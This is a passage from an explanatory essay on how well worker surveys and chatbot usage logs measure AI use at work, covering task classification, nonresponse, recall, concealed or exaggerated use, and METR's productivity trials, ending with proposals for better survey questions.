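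Use is also much more concentrated in the logs than in the survey. The ten most common tasks account for 53% of use in the ChatGPT data, 46% in the Claude data and 61% in the Copilot data, but only 22% in the survey. The table shows the largest task from each source.

| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation lists the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing texts | 0.1% | **15.1%** | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
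| Designing software or computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | **16.7%** | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Collecting information from online or printed sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | **23.2%** | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | **4.1%** | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

A few tasks like these cause most of the disagreement. When Bick and colleagues summed the squared differences between the survey and each log across tasks, the task with the largest difference accounted for 50% to 64% of the total. The sources match more closely on the order of tasks than on the size of each task's share. When only the order is compared, the correlations between the survey and the logs rise to between 0.35 and 0.57, and those between the logs to between 0.62 and 0.69.

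Bick and colleagues think the main reason is that the classifiers don't have the user's occupation. O*NET usually describes a task by its purpose, so when a lawyer uses ChatGPT to improve a paragraph of a brief, the work would count as part of preparing legal documents. The classifier has only the paragraph and the request, so it labels the task as editing. Requests from nurses, managers and estate agents can get the same label. The classifiers label 15.1% of ChatGPT use as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it as a task.

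Their example is an economics professor who has AI analyse data for a research project. O*NET lists "research topics in area of expertise" for professors, but a classifier would probably choose a task about analysing data, which isn't on the professor's list.

Directing operations shows the opposite effect. Many managers select it in the survey, but almost no single message in the logs looks like directing an organisation, because managers' messages look like emails, schedules and questions.

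The mislabelling matters most when researchers use logs to estimate how much each occupation uses AI. If they assign editing requests to the occupations that list editing as a task, the nurse's editing request counts as AI use by professional editors. Anthropic's early estimates for occupations used this method, and other economists have used those estimates to study AI's effect on jobs.

### What a defender of logs can answer

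The lawyer did ask for an edit, so the label describes the chat accurately. The problem comes from O*NET, which treats editing as the job of a few specialists. Because the survey relies on O*NET, most workers never saw editing among their ten tasks, and its figure of 0.1% is a far worse guide to how much people edit with AI than the 15.1% from ChatGPT logs. Bick and colleagues partly accept this. They suggest that logs would work better with a list of basic activities, such as writing or searching, and note that earlier rounds of the RPS that covered basic activities also found writing to be the most common.

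Researchers can also find out the user's occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report, used more than 800,000 work-related messages from US users who had given their role when signing up for ChatGPT Business. They sorted the messages from eight occupational groups, such as finance, design and marketing, into three kinds:

- 61.5% were generic, meaning the task is common to many occupations
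- 21.8% belonged to the user's own occupation
- 16.8% belonged to another occupation

On this evidence, the large generic categories in logs aren't just a result of missing job titles, because most messages concern widely shared tasks even when the job is known. But the 61.5% figure depends partly on how Chin and Richmond defined generic tasks. They counted a task as generic if it resembled work in most of the occupational groups, and they moved some tasks, including editing, into that category by hand.

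The 16.8% is a use of AI that the RPS is badly placed to find. Designers sent many messages about marketing and engineering, and people in every group outside finance asked for financial calculations. If a designer's ten tasks don't include financial calculations, the designer can't report using AI for them. Leaving out generic messages, tasks from other occupations made up 43.5% of the rest:

16.8 ÷ (16.8 + 21.8) = 0.435

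That figure may be too high, because Chin and Richmond appear to have considered users' occupations only after the model had labelled their messages. As with the economics professor, a user's ordinary work could therefore still be counted as another occupation's if the classifier picked a task from that occupation's list. They reduced this risk by also accepting tasks whose descriptions closely resembled those on the user's own list. The messages came from these users' individual accounts, so the results may not apply to company accounts.

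Some of the mismatch between the survey and the usage logs may arise because 332 tasks is too fine a division for any classifier. When Bick and colleagues merged the tasks into 37 broader groups, the survey's correlation with ChatGPT rose from 0.11 to 0.54, and with Claude from 0.34 to 0.54. The correlation with Copilot rose only from 0.10 to 0.21, so confusion between similar tasks can't fully explain the mismatch there.

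Differences between products and their users probably explain much of the remaining gap. In the Copilot data that Bick and colleagues used, editing made up 1.6% of use. In Microsoft's sample from February 2026, writing and editing together made up more than 20% of what users were trying to do. The classification method was nearly the same, but the later sample came from Microsoft 365 Copilot, which people use mostly at work and often alongside a document they are already writing.

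## When a worker's answer can be trusted

Usage logs leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, so anyone who wants to know how many workers use AI still has to ask them. Suppose 30% of the people in a survey say they write emails with AI. The press will report that 30% of workers write emails with AI, but this follows only if several other things are true:

1. The people who answered use AI about as much as the people who didn't.
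2. They notice when they are using AI.
3. They remember whether they used it, and how often.
4. They understand the question as its writers meant it.
5. They answer candidly.

If the claim is that AI makes workers more productive, they must also be able to judge how much it helps them.

Real surveys meet these conditions only roughly. A small error does little harm, so it matters how large each error is and whether it raises or lowers the figure.

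### People who don't answer

Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 employees use AI, and everyone receives a questionnaire about it. If 30% of the users and 20% of the non-users respond, there will be 120 responses from each group, and the survey will show 50% AI use when the true figure is 40%. The questionnaire's subject could easily cause this difference in response rates, because people are more likely to answer questions about something that interests them.

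The IBM study recruited volunteers through Slack, and 164 of the 380 who started did not finish. Of the 216 who finished, 53 used LLMs for work, or 24.5%. If none of the 164 used them for work, the share among everyone who started would be 53 ÷ 380, or 14%. If all of them did, it would be 217 ÷ 380, or 57%. Neither extreme is likely, but it isn't clear whether 24.5% is too high or too low. People with little to say about LLMs may have lost interest, but Brachman and colleagues asked more detailed questions of people who had used LLMs for a real task, which may have driven some of them away.

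Weighting corrects for differences in age, education and other known characteristics, but it can't correct the bias that arises if AI users are more likely to answer than non-users of the same age, education and occupation. Bick and colleagues accept that this could affect the RPS. Their strongest evidence against it is that a survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access found a similar figure for ChatGPT use. This is reassuring about the online panel, but it concerns ChatGPT use in general, not AI use at work.

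The RPS also tracks the government's figures for the share of workers in each broad occupational group, with a high correlation of 0.85 before weighting. The correlation after weighting is 1.00, but that is a weaker test because the economists weight the answers by occupation, which guarantees a nearly perfect match.

A newer problem is that some respondents may have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers asked people at the end of a survey whether they had used an LLM to complete it. Nobody recruited through Prolific said yes, but 38.8% of those recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another marketplace for small paid tasks, did. Some of the Mechanical Turk respondents may have been clicking at random, which would make their answers just as unreliable.

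Prolific's zero is probably slightly too low. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants with records of the studies they had completed. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of these cases. About half of the cases involved choices, ratings or exact answers, so tick-box surveys are affected too. Most of the participants also used other chatbots, which the researchers couldn't see. Even so, the survey of public sector workers, which used Prolific, is probably at greater risk of bias from who signs up to the platform than from chatbots answering for them.

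### AI that people don't notice

Bick and colleagues call their 45% a lower bound because people overlook AI that is built into other software. Kemp reports that in the second quarter of 2026, one in five US employees didn't know whether their organisation had integrated AI tools.

People can also make the opposite mistake and count other software as generative AI. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), researchers interviewed workers from a wide range of sectors. They first established what each person understood by "generative AI", so that they could steer the conversation back if someone confused it with similar products, such as older chatbots that only follow fixed rules. An online questionnaire can't do this, so someone who counts the scripted assistant on a supplier's website will be recorded as an AI user.

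The 45% is therefore a lower bound only if unreported use outweighs use reported by mistake, and if the panel isn't more enthusiastic about AI than the workforce as a whole. The first condition seems safe because so much office software now contains generative AI, but the second is harder to check.

Workers sometimes use a language model without noticing, which probably distorts the reported mix of uses more than the reported total. Workers know they have used a chatbot when it drafts a report for them, but may not notice when they accept a suggested phrase. Surveys are therefore likely to understate searching, summarising and light editing compared with drafting and coding.

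### Remembering how often

Researchers have compared social media users' memories with their logs for years. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), a study of TikTok, reports in its review that Facebook users overestimated how long they spent on the site and underestimated how many times they visited. TikTok users also tended to overestimate their time on the app.

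If the same is true of chatbots, workers answering surveys will overestimate the hours they spend on them and underestimate how often they use them. That is plausible, since a worker is more likely to remember an hour spent on a report with Claude than a dozen questions that took a minute each. But workers may remember chatbot use better than TikTok use, because they usually open a chatbot for a purpose and often open TikTok without one.

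At least one study, *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025), has compared how often workers said they used generative AI for their work with the number of queries they had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers at Microsoft, who plan software products and coordinate the teams that build them. 885 answered, and 731 of them allowed the researchers to look at their usage data.

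The rank correlation between reported use and query counts was 0.37, where 1 means that the two put people in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. Average query counts differed between the groups who gave different answers, so the answers contain some information, but they are a poor guide to how much any one person uses Copilot.

Forgetting is only one possible reason for the low figure:

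- The question covered every generative AI tool, and the logs covered one. A product manager who mostly uses another tool would look like someone who exaggerates.
- The question was about product management tasks, and the logs included all queries.
- Of the product managers who managed nobody, 62% chose "daily or almost daily". The survey can't distinguish between someone who sends three queries a day and someone who sends 50.

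A correlation also doesn't show whether workers' reports are too high or too low overall. If everyone reported using AI twice as often as they did, their ranking would stay the same and the correlation would still be 0.37. To find out whether workers overstate their use, researchers would need to ask each worker for a number and compare it with records from every tool that worker uses.

A diary relies less on memory because people record their use on the same day or as it happens. Four recent studies of AI use collected diaries in different ways.

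| Study | Who kept the diary | What they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Kobiella and colleagues | 21 young professionals on a master's-level course, for two weeks | How they used ChatGPT that day and how productive they felt |
| *Dear Diary* | Participants in a three-week trial of AI coding tools at Microsoft | Whether they used the tools that day, and ratings of their productivity and energy |
| *One Is Not Enough* | People who use several AI models in everyday life, for four days | Every use: the model, the prompt, the reason for choosing it and how satisfied they were |
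| *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* | Knowledge workers who went without LLMs | The prompt they wanted to enter, and how they did the task instead |

*If the Machine Is As Good As Me* (Kobiella, Flores López and colleagues, 2024) examined whether people still felt a sense of accomplishment. *Dear Diary* (2024) was a randomised trial that also asked people without the tools how they might have used them that day. The diary in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) is a clever way to catch small requests, because people are more likely to notice wanting to send a prompt when they can't.

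Diaries take effort to keep. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), each entry had six short multiple-choice questions and three follow-up questions. Someone who used AI 30 times a day would have to answer 270 questions a day, so the heaviest users are the most likely to skip entries. Kobiella and colleagues required entries on only seven of ten weekdays, and 21 of their 23 participants managed it. If people skip the diary on their busiest days, it won't record what they use AI for under pressure. Keeping a diary may also change what people do, since they know someone will read it.

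Diaries are therefore better for checking surveys than for replacing them. If a few hundred people answered the usual survey question and then kept a diary for a week, the diaries would show how accurate answers such as "a few times a week" are.

### Reading the options as intended

Changing the wording of a survey's list of AI uses can easily make it look as if workers' behaviour has changed. Gallup's top uses went from consolidating information and generating ideas in 2025 to writing and searching in 2026, so a reader might conclude that workers have gone from thinking with AI to writing with it.

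The 2025 items mostly describe the worker's goal, while the 2026 items mostly describe an activity or a product. Someone who has ChatGPT turn five reports into a one-page brief could tick "consolidate information" in 2025 and "writing and editing" in 2026 without doing anything differently. "Generate ideas" has no obvious equivalent among the 2026 uses that Kemp reports. People who ticked it in 2025 may have chosen "general assistance or problem-solving" in 2026, or none of the options.

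Gallup could settle this by giving each list to half of its respondents in the same week. Its February 2026 survey had 23,717 respondents, about half of them AI users, so each list would go to nearly 6,000 users. At that size, the random error would be one or two percentage points, and any larger difference would come from the wording.

The same problem arises within a single company. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) analyses 98 scored records from eleven teams in one software organisation. Ten of the teams used the same form, but the eleventh team's form worded the points on the frequency scale differently. The researchers warn that the scores may not mean the same thing. They also caution against treating people with low scores as non-users, an easy mistake with any scale that runs from "rarely" to "often".

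### Hiding AI use and exaggerating it

*Underreporting of AI use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), the best-known study of whether people admit to using AI, asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. About 60% said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. Since the students are each other's peers, the two figures should be about the same. The researchers then asked other students what could explain the gap, and most pointed to shame and the fear of seeming unable to do the work, according to *Are students hiding their AI use?* from the University of Chicago, where the researchers work.

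By this account, the true figure is closer to 90%. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said the researchers couldn't be certain without records of what students do on their computers.

Another possible explanation, also raised by the public broadcaster KQED, is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of an elite college, students overestimated their peers' use, especially students in groups that used AI less. However, the study compared their guesses with what other students reported, so under-reporting could produce the same result. The students who blamed shame were also guessing about other people's motives. The gap is good evidence that the 60% figure is too low, but weaker evidence that the 90% figure is right.

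Workers have reasons to hide AI use too. In an experiment by Atlassian, a software company, 961 US knowledge workers judged identical pieces of written work. When they were told that AI had helped, they rated the person who made it as lazier and less principled. Several surveys suggest that workers respond as one would expect:

- More than half of workers in a study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG admitted concealing their use of AI, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Are your employees lying to you?*
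- In a survey by the AI company Use.AI, 39% had handed in AI-assisted work without mentioning it, as Euronews' *Workers say AI makes them look more skilled than they are* (2026) reports.
- In a survey by the software company WalkMe, 32.5% had passed off AI work as their own, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*.

The respondents who hid their AI use from their managers were candid about it with a pollster, so these figures don't show that surveys greatly understate AI use at work. Underreporting is a more serious problem when the employer asks the questions, as in the IBM, Microsoft and Argonne studies. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* makes the same point about its own interviewer, who was a member of staff.

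Where employers encourage AI, people may instead exaggerate their use of it. Imas said in the podcast that a worker who is supposed to use AI but doesn't want to has a reason to overstate how much they use it. eWeek reports a Howdy.com survey in which 16% of professionals said they sometimes pretend to use AI. TechRadar's *It's not just you* describes a survey by the company GCheck in which nearly two-thirds had exaggerated their AI skills, but 24% had dismissed AI tools as useless even when the tools had helped. Lichtenberg reports that 28.3% of WalkMe's respondents admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2% in 2025.

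*Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees also lie about how much AI has helped them and feel pressure to use it even when it slows them down. A Microsoft product manager similarly told Ulloa and colleagues that coworkers were "flooding channels with the slightest possible AI experience to appear relevant".

Companies with a commercial interest in AI ran most of these surveys, and none of the surveys compared the answers with what people had done. It is also unclear how many people exaggerate their use to both their boss and a pollster. Still, a survey run by an employer that promotes AI is probably more likely to overstate use than to understate it. Ulloa and colleagues found that 68% of managers said they encouraged staff to use generative AI, but only 47% of staff said their manager did. The managers surveyed may not have supervised the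 staff surveyed, but managers also have an obvious reason to give the answer their company wants.

Sehgal and colleagues tested more directly whether people answer honestly about something embarrassing, in this case using AI to complete paid studies. They asked 504 people on Prolific outright whether they had ever done so, and 11.3% said yes. Another 1,996 took part in a list experiment, which hides each person's answer by asking only how many statements on a list are true. Some lists include an extra statement about using AI on a study. If the average count is 1.50 without that statement and 1.64 with it, about 14% of people counted it.

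The list experiment estimated AI use at 14.2%, not significantly different from the 11.3% who admitted it when asked directly. So people were barely more willing to admit using AI when nobody could identify their answer. Yet 68.4% of a different group, who donated their ChatGPT histories, had used ChatGPT on a study at least once.

The two groups aren't directly comparable, because everyone who donated a history used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 63% of the people in the survey did so. Even if none of the others had ever used AI on a study, one would expect a figure for the whole survey of about:

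0.63 × 0.684 = 0.43, or 43%.

In the donated histories, 68.4% of participants had used ChatGPT on at least one study, three times the share people reported, even with the list experiment. But these participants had completed about 1,750 studies each on average, and only 13.5% had used ChatGPT on 2% or more of them. Some people may also have been counted by mistake, because the AI model that labelled the submissions agreed with a human on only 88% of the 100 checked.

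Forgetting seems to explain much of the gap better than embarrassment does. Someone who pasted a single question into ChatGPT two years ago may not remember it, or may not think it worth mentioning, like the IBM pilot participants who had played with an LLM but said they had never used one. The list experiment doesn't rule out embarrassment, though. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on why people give respectable answers, warns that techniques for hiding answers can confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

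When workers misreport using AI for ordinary tasks, they are probably more often misremembering than hiding something. Few people would be embarrassed to tell an anonymous pollster that they use AI to write emails, but they may well be embarrassed to say that they hand over work they are paid to do themselves. Surveys are therefore likely to be least accurate about how much of the work AI does.

### Judging how much AI helps

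Gallup's productivity ratings, which run from 65% for search or research to 77% for coding and automation, are useful only if people can tell how much AI helps them.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with a randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI allowed. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

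Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had reduced their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI in late 2026, because coding tools have improved greatly since the trial. The trial was also small, and the developers knew their code so well that AI had less to add. Their mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more likely to still matter. They got this wrong even though they were experts, had just done the work, and were asked about time, which is easier to judge than productivity. They may have confused less effort with less time, since waiting for an AI to write code is more relaxing than writing it.

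METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR concluded that the results probably understated the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. So a randomised trial, like a survey, can miss people and tasks that differ from the ones it includes.

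METR's trial shows that a survey figure like 77% can't establish how large AI's benefit is, or even that it exists for everyone who reports it. But the trial doesn't show that Gallup's respondents are wrong, and most workers may be right. Gallup asks whether AI has had a positive effect on productivity, and a worker might reasonably say yes because the work is better, not because it is faster. The ranking of uses is a little more reliable, provided people misjudge each use by about the same amount, which nobody has tested.

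Other surveys suggest that people separate time from effort. Among the Microsoft product managers who managed nobody, 81% agreed that generative AI often saves them time, but 56% said the effort their work required hadn't fallen. In the Howdy.com survey, a third of professionals said that learning, using and checking AI took as much time as they used to spend without it. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers disagree with their bosses. Bosses use AI more than their staff and have more freedom to stop work early when they finish something, so both groups may be right about their own days.

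A worker's answer about their own time can be accurate and still leave out the effect on colleagues. The technology newsletter Platformer cites a CNBC finding that about 40% of "workslop", AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance, comes from colleagues of the same rank and at least 16% from people higher up. Suppose a manager saves 30 minutes by sending out an AI-written plan without checking it, and four members of staff each spend 15 minutes working out what it means. The manager can truthfully report saving time, although the team as a whole has spent an extra 30 minutes.

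### What a better survey would ask

Most of these problems come from asking people to generalise about months of work. Questions about the last working day, or about one recent task, are easier to answer. If a survey reaches people evenly across the week, the share who used AI on their last working day is also a good estimate of daily use. The table lists suggested replacements for common questions.

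| To find out | Common question | Better question | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone uses AI | "Do you use AI in your job?" | "On your last working day, did you use any of these for work?", with a list that includes AI search summaries and suggested email replies | People still miss AI that works in the background |
| What they use it for | "Which of these do you use AI for?" | "Did you have AI draft something new? Improve something you had written? Advise you on a decision? Check work against requirements?" | Some requests fit two answers |
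| How common AI is for a task | The same list, for AI users only | "Which of these tasks did you do?", then "For which did you use AI?" | The list can't cover every task |
| How much AI contributed | Rarely asked | "For the last document you finished with AI, who supplied the main points, and who wrote most of the sentences?" | People may be embarrassed to answer |
| Whether it helped | "Has AI improved your productivity?" | "How long did that task take, including checking? How long did the last similar one take without AI?" | People can misjudge both times |

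The last row would improve on a general rating, but the developers in METR's study would probably have got it wrong too. Only a trial that randomly assigns who uses AI, or for which tasks, can measure the benefit properly.

A survey should also ask some respondents to describe their latest use in their own words before they see a list. This would show whether people tick "search" only because it is listed. When pollsters introduce new questions, they could keep asking part of the sample the old ones, so that answers can still be compared over time.

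Linking some answers to records, with consent, would be the most valuable addition. OpenAI did this for a different subject in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Researchers asked users 11 questions in a pop-up window and linked the answers to the same people's conversations, which software classified so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The same method would work for a question such as "What did you use ChatGPT for at work yesterday?", though it would cover only one product. Asking people to donate their histories from every chatbot they use would cover more.

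Who takes part can also skew studies that rely on donated data. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, 2,884 people qualified to donate their ChatGPT histories, and 767 (27%) completed the study and donated them. Only 425 of those later shared their Prolific records too. These 425 had used ChatGPT about as much as the people who donated only their histories, which is encouraging, but nobody can make that comparison for the 2,117 who never donated a history. At Microsoft, 83% of the product managers who answered the survey agreed to share their data, probably in part because their employer already had it.

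Longer questionnaires also lose respondents, as IBM's did. A large survey could instead give each person a short, random selection of the questions and combine the results.
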